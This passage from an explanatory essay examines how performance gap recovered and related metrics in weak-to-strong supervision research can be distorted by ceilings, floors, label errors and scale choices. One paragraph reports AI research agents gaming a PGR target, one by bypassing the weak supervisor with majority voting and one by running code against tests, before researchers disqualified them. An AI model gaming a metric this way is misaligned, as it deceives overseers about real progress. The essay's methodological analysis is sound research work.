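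Raising the ceiling along with the student was the right choice. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the extra training moves the student from 61% to 63% and the ceiling from 70% to 72%. PGR rises from 10% to 25%, but it would have risen to 30% against the old ceiling. An underestimated ceiling can also distort a trend with size. If large models need more careful tuning to show what they can do, a standard recipe underestimates their ceilings more than those of small models, and PGR looks too high for the largest students, which could conceal a decline. If the recipe suits large models better, PGR looks too high for the smallest students, which could create an apparent decline.

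Changing the training method can move the ceiling by more than the effects researchers want to detect. In another comparison in the same paper, training on correct labels reached 72% with a linear probe and 82% with fine-tuning. A student at 70% with a supervisor at 60% would have a PGR of 83% against the probe and 45% against the fine-tuned model.

The ceiling also depends on the number and quality of correct labels. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 70B (released in 2023) on high-school and college science questions. It scored 48.3% with no examples, 56.8% with ten solved examples in its prompt, and 52.8% after fine-tuning on 160 examples. They couldn't fine-tune on many more because hard questions were scarce and they needed the rest for testing. On trivia questions that require several facts, fine-tuning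 scored 75.1% and prompting with solved examples scored 72.9% when both used worked reasoning, so the method that gave the higher ceiling differed between the two tasks.

The ceiling may also reflect new learning, since training on correct chess moves could teach a model some chess it didn't know. In that case, it would be misleading to describe the whole gap as existing ability that weak labels failed to elicit.

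### PGRs from different papers

Papers don't always define PGR's reference points the same way. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their weak supervisors on the task, but *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* uses chat models as released, after extensive training to answer questions. Its figures imply that Llama 3 8B Instruct, the supervisor on school mathematics, scored about 74.8%. After plain fine-tuning, the student scored only 0.4 points higher than the supervisor, so PGR was 7%. If the supervisor had scored 60%, the same student score would have meant a PGR of 75%, although a worse supervisor would probably have produced a worse student too.

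Papers also differ in which labels they give the ceiling model. Dong and colleagues give it correct labels for both the supervisor's and the student's training examples, while Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give it correct labels only for the student's. More labels usually mean a higher ceiling and a lower PGR, so plotting PGRs from several papers on one curve against model size would mix these choices with the effect of size.

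The definition matters even more when PGR is a target to optimise, as it was for the AI agents that Wen and colleagues set to work on weak supervision. The researchers chose their two models partly because the gap between them was large. A large gap makes the ratio more stable, but the headline PGR of 0.97 is still specific to that pair. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the work, reports that the same method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. It describes a PGR of 1 as the best performance the strong model could deliver, although the technical write-up uses the usual ceiling.

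Anything that raises the student's score raises PGR, whether or not the weak labels contributed. On mathematics, one agent bypassed the supervisor and had the student pick the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On coding, an agent ran the programs against tests and read off the results. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Legitimate methods can have a milder version of the same problem. One method that reached a PGR of 0.93 combined the predictions of 16 trained models, which would probably help models trained on correct labels too. A fair ceiling for that method would also combine 16 models, just as the reward-modeling ceiling had to include the extra round of training.

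### Measures with other reference points

Publishing the student, supervisor and ceiling scores at every size would let readers calculate the gain in points, PGR and the shortfall. The student's raw score is enough to judge whether larger students do better under a given supervisor. The shortfall measures how much performance is lost by using weak labels instead of correct ones, but neither measure is enough to judge whether the weak labels were worth having.

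Xue and colleagues measure the shortfall more strictly, as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. This measure captures differences between models that have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Under certain conditions on the models' features, the student's squared error is approximately this difference plus the ceiling model's own error.

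The outperforming ratio of Dong and colleagues divides a control model's error by the student's, so it uses neither the weak score nor the ceiling. The control is of the same kind that Agrawal and colleagues use, the large model trained only on the supervisor's correct labels. A ratio above 1 means the student did better by learning from the supervisor than it would have by training on those labels directly, and a ratio below 1 means it did worse.

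The outperforming ratio can disagree with PGR. In the example with 400 correct labels, the large model trained directly on them has an error of about 67, in the same units as before. When the overlap is 10, the student's error is 29 and the ratio is 2.3. When the overlap is 90, the student's PGR is 53%, but its error is 101 and the ratio is 0.66, so it does worse than the directly trained model. The outperforming ratio's reference point also moves. With more correct labels, the supervisor, the student and the directly trained model all improve, and the paper finds that this can lower both PGR and the outperforming ratio.

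Hase and colleagues take the large model without any task training as their baseline. They study easy-to-hard generalization, where the training labels are correct but come from easier questions than the test. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Another version of the ratio uses three scores for the same model on hard questions: after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training examples. The researchers chose the last score as the baseline because a large model with no training examples can greatly outperform a small trained one. Suppose a small supervisor scores 40%, a large model with no training examples scores 60%, the large model trained by the supervisor scores 62%, and the ceiling is 70%. Performance gap recovered (PGR) uses the supervisor's score as the baseline, so the large model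 recovers 22 of 30 points, or 73%. If the baseline is instead the large model's score with no training examples, it recovers 2 of 10 points, or 20%.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100% across four datasets. With high-school training questions and college test questions, it was near 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is some evidence against a decline with size, but the 95% interval for the largest model was 97% plus or minus 59 points, so a substantial decline could have gone undetected. SGR did fall as the training questions got easier. For the 70-billion-parameter model tested on college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

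The denominator of SGR may also change with size, possibly in the opposite direction to that of PGR. Larger models tend to do better without training, which can leave less room for hard examples to improve them. If easy examples added 4 points at both sizes, while hard ones added 10 points to a small model and 5 to a large one, SGR would rise from 40% to 80% even though the gain from easy examples had not changed.

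### Large differences in error at a PGR near 1

A ratio of errors can reveal differences that PGR compresses. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. The supervisor has few units, and the student has a very large number. The student's training stops early, before it copies the supervisor's mistakes.

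The paper shows that, for one type of network, the student's error shrinks at least as fast as the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.49, under an assumption it describes as widely verified. For a simpler linear network, the exponent is 2. The table applies both exponents to three supervisors, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The ceiling's error is set to zero, so PGR is the share of the supervisor's error that the student removes.

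| Supervisor's error | Student's error, exponent 1.49 | PGR | Student's error, exponent 2 | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 68% | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 90% | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.000034 | 97% | 0.000001 | 99.9% |

In the last row, the two PGRs are only 3 percentage points apart, but one student's error is 34 times the other's. Medvedev and colleagues therefore conclude that PGR is "not a fine enough measure."

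The table covers only an improving supervisor, but another of the paper's results applies directly to larger students. If the supervisor is as good as its features allow, no student of this kind, however large, can reduce its error below roughly the square of the supervisor's. This limit does not apply to the ceiling. With a supervisor error of 0.3, the student's error might stop falling at about 0.09 while the ceiling's error continued to fall from 0.06 to 0.01. PGR would then drop from 88% to 72% with no change in the student's error, much as it does on the chess puzzles.

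## How do ceilings and floors distort a trend?

Every gain is a difference between test scores, and a test may not show a real difference if it is too easy (a ceiling effect) or too hard (a floor effect). This kind of ceiling is unrelated to the strong ceiling in PGR. The same test may be too hard for a small model and too easy for a large one, so these effects alone can produce a trend with model size.

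### Questions that can't add to a gain

A model's gain from supervision is the number of questions it gets right only after supervision, minus the number it gets right only before, divided by the total. Questions it gets right both times or wrong both times add nothing to the gain. Suppose supervision corrects a third of the questions that a model gets wrong but could learn to answer. If a test of 1,000 questions has 300 of these, the gain is 10 percentage points. If a larger model has only 60, the gain is 2 points, even though supervision worked equally well on the questions it could affect.

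Errors in the answer key lower the highest possible score. If 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores 95%. When the errors in the key are unrelated to the model's own, a model with a true accuracy of p scores 0.05 + 0.9p on average, so every gain shrinks by a tenth. The maximum AUROC also falls to 0.95 if the two classes are the same size.

Guessing scores about 50% on a test with two options per question and 25% on a test with four. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores about 95%, which leaves a range of 45 points on the two-option test and 70 on the four-option test. Teaching a model the answers to another 10% of the questions raises its score by 4.5 points on the two-option test and 7 on the four-option test, partly because it would have guessed some of them correctly anyway.

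Burns and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into question-answer pairs, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing gives 50% on all 22 of their language tasks. On the chess puzzles, the model has to produce the move, and a random guess is rarely right. Gains in points on the two kinds of task therefore aren't comparable. Performance gap recovered (PGR) corrects for a floor that shrinks all score differences by the same factor, because the numerator and denominator shrink equally, but it doesn't correct for compression that is stronger for some scores than for others.

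### A constant benefit that seems to rise and fall

Uneven compression is easiest to see on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of an accuracy p are log(p/(1 − p)). This scale is 0 at 50% accuracy and stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In this invented example, supervision adds 1 unit of log-odds at every model size.

| Model | Log-odds before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) |
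|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −3 to −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7 |
| Fairly weak | −1.5 to −0.5 | 18.2% | 37.8% | 20 |
| Middling | 0 to 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23 |
| Fairly strong | 1.5 to 2.5 | 81.8% | 92.4% | 11 |
| Strong | 3 to 4 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 3 |

The measured gain rises from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks to 3, though nothing about supervision has changed. A study that covered only the upper half of the range, from the middling model to the strong one, would report a steep decline. One that covered only the lower half would report a rise, and it could also miss a real decline. If supervision added 2 units to the weak model and 1 to the middling one, the weak model would go from 4.7% to 26.9%. Its gain of 22 points would look much like the middling model's 23, although the benefit had halved. (Whether log-odds are the right scale for calling a benefit constant is a separate question.)

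Medical researchers have the same problem when they ask which patients benefit most from an operation. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* simulated patients whose well-being before surgery depended on obesity but whose improvement afterward didn't. An artificial ceiling on the questionnaire compressed the gains of patients near the top, and standard regressions then gave badly biased estimates of obesity's effect.

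A ceiling effect can push PGR in the opposite direction from the gain in points. Suppose a supervisor scores 50% and each student gets halfway from the supervisor to its strong ceiling, measured in log-odds. With strong ceilings of 88.1%, 98.2% and 99.8%, the students score 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%, so PGR rises from 61% to 79% to 91%. If the largest student got only 40% of the way, its PGR would still be 84%, well above the smallest student's.

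This may account for part of the rise in PGR with student size on the original language tasks. Burns and colleagues plot accuracy on each dataset separately, so readers can see how close the curves come to 100%. But the plots label the datasets with numbers instead of names, so readers can't tell which ones other researchers have found too easy.

### Near-perfect scores in a replication

The 2024 replication by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, hit ceilings on some of those datasets. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets: the original 22 tasks, a second version of SciQ and two additions. On OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets, which test moral judgement, the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999, so the gap was less than 0.001, too small for a meaningful PGR. EleutherAI reasonably left these four datasets out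 of its other results, so they provide no evidence about weak supervision either way.

It is also suspicious that a model with half a billion parameters did so well. The Allen Institute for AI, which built OpenBookQA, included only questions that two simple algorithms got wrong, and it reports that strong neural baselines reached about 50%. Better pretraining could explain a large improvement on that, but an AUROC above 0.999 means the model ranked a wrong answer above a right one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs. A score that high also requires an almost perfect answer key. If only 0.5% of the labels were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would reach about 0.995, and it would be surprising if a set of moral judgements were more consistent than that.

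A more likely explanation is that the prepared data contained a giveaway. Right and wrong answers might have differed in format, or some test questions might have overlapped with the training set. EleutherAI doesn't give a cause. One quick check is to train a classifier on the answers without the questions. If it also scores close to 1, the dataset doesn't test the intended skill, and researchers should drop it at every model size, including those too small to reach a perfect score.

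EleutherAI also trained logistic regression and 50-nearest-neighbour probes on activations from the middle of Llama 3 8B, using the weak supervisor's labels. The probes did poorly on many datasets but occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. Some PGRs were so low that the plot cut them off. A PGR that low could come from a very bad probe or from a small gap. To compare probe settings, EleutherAI plotted the difference in AUROC between the probes and the weak labels, which doesn't require dividing by the gap.

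None of EleutherAI's changes to the training method consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training. The group suggests that the ordinary method may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, even a good new method could have improved on it only slightly, and the negative results are weak evidence of how the methods would do on harder tasks.

### A ceiling that could pass for a decline

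*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), a follow-up by two EleutherAI researchers, shows how weak labels can seem to lose value as models improve. Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and weak ones that cost a tenth as much. Their main experiments used the same pair of models on seven datasets, none among the four with near-perfect scores. They also compared Llama 3 8B with two more capable students on MMLU, a set of exam questions, using weak labels that were 70.2% accurate.

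With Llama 3 8B, even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably elicit what the model knew. With Llama 3 70B, 256 were enough to elicit most of it. With GPT-4o-mini, the researchers found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying. OpenAI's training service required at least 10 examples, and 10 correct ones already gave 92% accuracy.

The benefit of weak labels would fall to zero in a plot against model capability. But the baseline of 10 correct labels left at most 8 points to gain, and fewer if some of the test labels were wrong. Mallen and Belrose also point out that GPT-4o-mini differed from the Llama models in its post-training and in how they fine-tuned it. The result doesn't show whether weak labels would help a model like GPT-4o-mini on a task where 10 correct labels weren't enough to score well.

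Many benchmarks no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of the top five scores on each of 60 language benchmarks with the expected error, and rated 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. Those ratings applied to 55% of benchmarks over five years old and 43% of those under two, although the trend with age was not statistically significant. All 22 of the original weak-to-strong language tasks come from datasets published in 2020 or earlier.

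The formula for these ratings uses the square root of the number of questions, a debatable choice meant to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. It treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, so a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 points instead of 0.3. With the actual number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks kept the same rating, although the ranking changed little. The ratings also apply only to leading models, and a benchmark that can't separate those may still work well for a model with a billion parameters.

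### Harder questions and cleaner labels

Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't remove a ceiling effect. It would measure the strong model's 3-point gain more precisely, but it would still be 3 points. Harder questions give that model more room to improve, but small models would score near chance on them.

Mixing easy and hard questions is a better compromise because it reduces the distortion. In the constant-benefit example, every question was equally hard. If difficulty were instead spread evenly from 3 log-odds units below the middling model's ability to 3 above, the weak, middling and strong models would gain 10, 15 and 6 points instead of 7, 23 and 3. A study that compared only the middling and strong models would still find a decline.

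Choosing hard questions by looking for those that good models fail also selects questions with errors in the answer key. Suppose 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong and a model gives the true answer to 95% of the questions. Its answers would disagree with the key on 9.5% of the questions, and the key would be wrong on half of those. A perfect model would score 50% on a new test made from these questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite a real example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI reported that many of the problems that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

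Researchers can also correct the labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguities. They found that leading models of the time still failed on some simple tasks, such as elementary mathematics problems, and that label errors had obscured these failures. Label errors can also hide gains from supervision. If they cap scores on a test at 95%, a model that scores 94% seems to have almost nothing left to learn. If the model still makes real errors on 1% of the examples, fixing them all would only lower its measured error rate from 6% to 5%.

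Wrong labels do more damage when better models are less likely to match them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a corrected version of a test in which models identify the meaning of a word in context. The correction changed the labels of 211 of the 4,917 items. On those items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5, which raised its score on the whole test by 3.8 points. Under the old labels, any training that moved a model from the listed answer to the true one would have counted as a loss. If large models are more likely to change their answers in this way, their measured gains will be too low.

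In a weak-to-strong experiment, the source of faulty test labels may also supply the labels that train the strong ceiling model. That model can learn to reproduce the source's systematic errors, which the test then counts as correct. A student trained by a weak supervisor may not reproduce them as often, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be too low even if it had learned the task equally well.

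Checking every label by hand is expensive, so the word-sense project sent human experts only the labels that conflicted with the predictions of a panel of models. The experts made the final decision. This avoids most of the manual checking, but an error that the models share with the original annotators will probably go unnoticed.

### Item response models

Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate a model's ability from which questions it answers correctly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies a version with two parameters for each question:

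probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Researchers first estimate a and b from the answers of many models, and can then estimate θ for a new one. If supervision raises θ by 1, the gain is 1 whether the model started near the floor or the ceiling. The method also selects questions to suit each model, so a strong model doesn't spend most of the test on questions it is certain to get right.

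The estimates can also help find faulty labels, which is the purpose of *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). If weak models tend to get a question right and strong models wrong, *a* will be negative, and the answer key is worth checking.

No such model can recover information that the test didn't collect. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated test-takers of increasing ability on a fixed set of questions. When 0.2% of them had perfect scores, the top fifth had 369 distinct ability estimates. When 24.7% had perfect scores, the top fifth had only 43, because everyone with a perfect score has the same answers and so gets the same estimate. An item response model would run into the same problem on the four datasets that EleutherAI set aside.

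The basic model also assumes that supervision helps equally on every question, once ability is measured on the right scale. If it helps more on easy questions, gains will seem to shrink as models improve. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. A small model starts at 50% on the easy half and 1.8% on the hard half, while a large model starts at 98.2% and 50%. The table shows the gain on the whole test when supervision raises both models' log-odds on a given question by the same amount.

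| Units added to easy questions | Units added to hard questions | Small model's gain (points) | Large model's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 7 |

In the second row, the gain falls by more than half because the large model already knows the answers to the questions where supervision helps most. *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* (Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in education, total scores can't distinguish a treatment that helps weaker pupils more from one that helps more on easier questions. In a randomised trial of a reading programme, pupils of different prior ability appeared to benefit differently, but an analysis of their individual answers showed that the differences came from how easy the questions were. Researchers could run the same analysis on weak supervision if studies published each model's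 answer to each question, not just its overall score.

### Treating a perfect score as a lower bound

When only total scores are available, a Tobit model can partly correct for a ceiling. It treats the maximum score as "at least this much" and assumes a distribution, usually a normal one, to estimate how much higher the true scores go. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, applied this to differences between two tests taken by the same people. In their simulations, ignoring the ceiling understated the gain by about 14% to 39% when 10% to 30% of first scores were at the maximum and the true scores were equally spread on both tests. In real data from 96 people who memorised lists of 12 words, the correction raised the estimated average gain from 0.18 words to 0.38.

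A study of many datasets could treat those with near-perfect scores in this way instead of dropping them. But the correction would count high scores on a dataset with a giveaway as evidence of high ability, so the study would have to check the data first. The answer also depends on the assumed distribution, especially when many scores are at the maximum.

A small effect isn't always due to a ceiling. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a survey experiment on attitudes to policy risks, found smaller effects on attitudes in one of its studies and tested whether people had started too close to the top of the scale. Refitting the data with a Tobit model gave no evidence that a ceiling had suppressed the effects. Researchers who attribute a decline to a ceiling in a weak-supervision study should run a similar test.

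### Keeping only questions with room to improve

Another option is to measure the gain only on questions the model got wrong before supervision. This removes the questions that were too easy, but it introduces regression to the mean. Some of the failures were bad luck, so the model will get some of those questions right on a second attempt even if it has learned nothing.

In the invented results below, each model always gets some questions right, always gets others wrong, and gets the rest right half the time. Supervision has no effect. The last column shows the model's accuracy on a second run for the questions it failed on the first. A researcher would count this accuracy as a gain from 0%.

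| Model | Always right | Always wrong | Right half the time | Accuracy | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| Medium | 60% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 17 |
| Large | 85% | 5% | 10% | 90% | 25 |

The false gain triples from the small model to the large one because chance accounts for a larger share of the large model's few failures. If the real benefit declines with size, adding this false gain could make the trend look flat or even rising.

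A second run before supervision solves this. The researcher uses the first run to choose the questions and the second to measure the baseline, so the baseline already includes the lucky recoveries and the apparent gain in all three rows drops to zero on average. Each model would still be tested on a different set of questions, and the large model's set would contain the hardest questions and the most errors in the answer key. Using only questions that every model failed would make the sets identical, but it would leave few questions and keep those errors.

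## Can the choice of metric create or remove a shrinking gain?

Suppose supervision raises a small model's accuracy from 60% to 70% and a large model's from 90% to 95%. Whether the gain shrinks with size depends on how a researcher expresses it.

| Measure of the gain | Small model | Large model | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 5 | halves |
| Log-odds | 0.44 | 0.75 | grows by about 70% |
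| Share of errors removed | 25% | 50% | doubles |

The share of errors removed is the fall in the error rate divided by the original error rate, so it is 10/40 for the small model and 5/10 for the large one. All three rows come from the same four accuracies, and each is a standard way to report results. On another scale, the arcsine of the square root of accuracy, which statisticians have long used for percentages, the gains are nearly equal, at 0.105 and 0.096. Metrics can disagree like this well before the large model gets every question right.

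### Declines that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists call a difference of differences an interaction, and they have met the same problem in research on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in another. Recall is only an indirect measure of the quality of the information in memory, and nobody knows the exact curve that connects the two, so the larger drop doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves, all rising. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower under the last.

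*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example using travel time. On a 100 km trip, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

An interaction is removable if some monotone rescaling makes the gains equal. A monotone rescaling can stretch or squeeze parts of the scale, but it keeps all scores in the same order. The decline from 10 points to 5 is removable. Two kinds of decline are not:

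- Supervision helps the small model and hurts the large one. A rescaling that preserves order can't turn a loss into a gain.
- Supervision helps both models but reverses their ranking. If the small model goes from 60% to 80% and the large one from 70% to 75%, the large model's gain covers a stretch of the scale that lies inside the small model's, so it is smaller on every scale.

Both are crossover interactions because the lines cross when supervision is on the horizontal axis and each model has its own line. Plots of weak supervision usually put model size on that axis instead, so the reversed ranking doesn't look like a crossover.

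*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a rule for both kinds. Testing two model sizes with and without supervision produces three effects: the average gain from supervision, the average advantage of the larger model, and half the difference between the two gains, which measures the decline. The smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the opening example, the effects are 7.5, 27.5 and 2.5 points, so the decline is uninterpretable. In the example with the reversed ranking, they are 12.5, 2.5 and 7.5 points, so the rule does not rule out the decline.

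If supervision helps every model and leaves their ranking unchanged, some rescaling makes all the gains equal, no matter how many model sizes are tested. That rescaling might be very strange, though, and Loftus shows that even rough knowledge of the curve can rule out some rescalings.

A shrinking gain in accuracy points is more informative when scores are low. Near a perfect score, accuracy rises more and more slowly with underlying ability. If the gain in points there is constant or growing from a weaker model to a stronger one, the underlying benefit must be growing, but if the gain is shrinking, the benefit may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Near the bottom of the range, accuracy rises faster and faster with ability, so a shrinking gain in points implies that the underlying benefit shrank too. This would be the case if supervision took one model from 5% to 15% and a stronger one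 from 30% to 35%, provided the curve of accuracy against ability was still steepening at that point.

The choice of scale matters less when two students have the same weak supervisor, because the student with the higher score then has the larger gain over the supervisor on every monotone scale. In the vision experiment by Burns and colleagues, the gain over AlexNet was 4.1 points for the less capable student and 7.6 points for the more capable one, so the more capable student has the larger gain on any such scale. Performance gap recovered (PGR) could still fall, and did, because it also depends on each student's own strong ceiling.

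Crossovers are uncommon, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed a year of articles in a journal on ageing and classified only four of the 66 significant interactions they found as nonremovable. Many of the others were borderline, meaning that one factor seemed to have no effect in one condition. A claim that supervision helps small models but does nothing for large ones describes a borderline interaction. A zero effect stays zero on any scale, so in principle no rescaling can remove the decline. But the claim needs good evidence that the effect on large models is zero, and a test can't provide it if those models already score near the maximum.

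The extra confidence term that Burns and colleagues tried may show a crossover in the other direction, since it greatly helped the largest students and slightly hurt smaller ones. If that harm was more than noise, the term's benefit grew with student size on any scale used for the metric.

More recently, Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists right-or-wrong outcomes and bounded scales among the cases where the choice of scale can make an interaction appear or disappear. Benchmark accuracy has both properties. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) develops a test for whether rescaling the outcome can remove an interaction.

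### What exact-match scoring does to a constant gain

Researchers have had a related dispute about sudden jumps in ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produces most of these jumps. Their argument is about scores, but it also applies to gains.

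Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then an answer of L tokens is right with probability p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false but use it as an approximation. In the table, answers are 20 tokens long and supervision always adds 2 percentage points to the accuracy of each token.

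| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Gain in exact match (points) | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 82% | 1.2% to 1.9% | 0.7 | 4.0 to 3.6 |
| 90% to 92% | 12.2% to 18.9% | 6.7 | 2.0 to 1.6 |
| 97% to 99% | 54.4% to 81.8% | 27 | 0.6 to 0.2 |

The gain in exact match is about 40 times as large in the last row as in the first, even though supervision removes 0.4 wrong tokens per answer in every row. Exact match can also hide a decline. If supervision takes a small model from 90% to 94% per token and a large one from 98% to 99%, the gain per token falls from 4 points to 1, but the gain in exact match falls only from 17 points to 15.

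Other scoring rules have the opposite effect. Researchers often let a model attempt a problem several times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose supervision adds 5 points to the chance of success on each attempt, taking a weak model from 10% to 15% and a stronger one from 30% to 35%. With ten independent attempts, the weak model's score rises by 15 points, from 65% to 80%, while the stronger model's rises by 1.5 points, from 97.2% to 98.7%. A study using this rule would report a steep decline in the gain from supervision.

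Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On multiplication and addition problems, accuracy on long answers seemed to jump with scale. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that would need changing, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models were above chance on exact match.

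They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. This percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since common metrics will have more jumps whatever the cause. Comparing metrics on fixed outputs gives stronger evidence. When the researchers switched from multiple-choice grade to the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, the jumps for Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

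### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Some jumps in score remain when results are plotted against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets repeatedly during training. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, including the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to climb.

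On MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right option or the Brier score. This check is less relevant to GSM8K, where exact-match scoring could produce an apparent threshold by itself. The Brier score, where lower is better, also improved somewhat before the threshold, but that can happen without any new knowledge. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, and one that divides it equally scores 0.75. Supervision that only taught a model to be less sure of its guesses would therefore improve its Brier score but not its accuracy.

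If supervision can only bring out knowledge a model already has, its benefit on MMLU should be about zero above a loss of 2.2 and could be positive below it. In a study with models on both sides of that threshold, gains would grow with scale, and changing the metric wouldn't and shouldn't remove that trend.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that jumps can also occur because training succeeds with some random seeds and fails with others. The researchers trained small models on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. The clusters remained when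 the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

The same clustering appeared in Qwen2.5, a family of full-sized language models. In each of 80 runs, Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, then trained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, which is chance level. The loss also fell into two clusters. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every run scored around chance or better. Resetting parts of a trained model only imitates independent training runs, but the results show that the clusters aren't limited to toy problems.

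When scores cluster, whether a gain shrinks with scale can depend on how a study combines its runs. Suppose failed runs score 20% and successful runs 80%, and supervision turns a fifth of all runs from failures into successes. The mean gain is then 12 points at every model size. For a small model whose success rate rises from 40% to 60%, the median score rises from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 points. For a large model whose success rate rises from 80% to 100%, the median stays at 80%. A study that reports medians would therefore find that the gain vanishes with scale, even though the mean gain is constant.

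Averaging over questions can be just as misleading. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. The two patterns roughly cancelled among the smaller models, so the average was flat, then climbed quickly once both groups were improving.

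Wu and Lo used a continuous metric, a variant of the Brier score based only on the probability of the correct option relative to the others. It smoothed the jump on questions in Persian, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. One of the hard questions asks which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct one.

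Wu and Lo defined difficulty by how well the smaller models did, so some of the later improvement on hard questions could be regression to the mean. Regression can't explain the later improvement on easy questions, because it would pull those scores down. A flat average gain from supervision could hide opposite trends in the same way. A researcher would have to calculate the gains separately for easy and hard questions to find them, because no rescaling of the average would reveal them.

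### Log-probability isn't a rescaled accuracy

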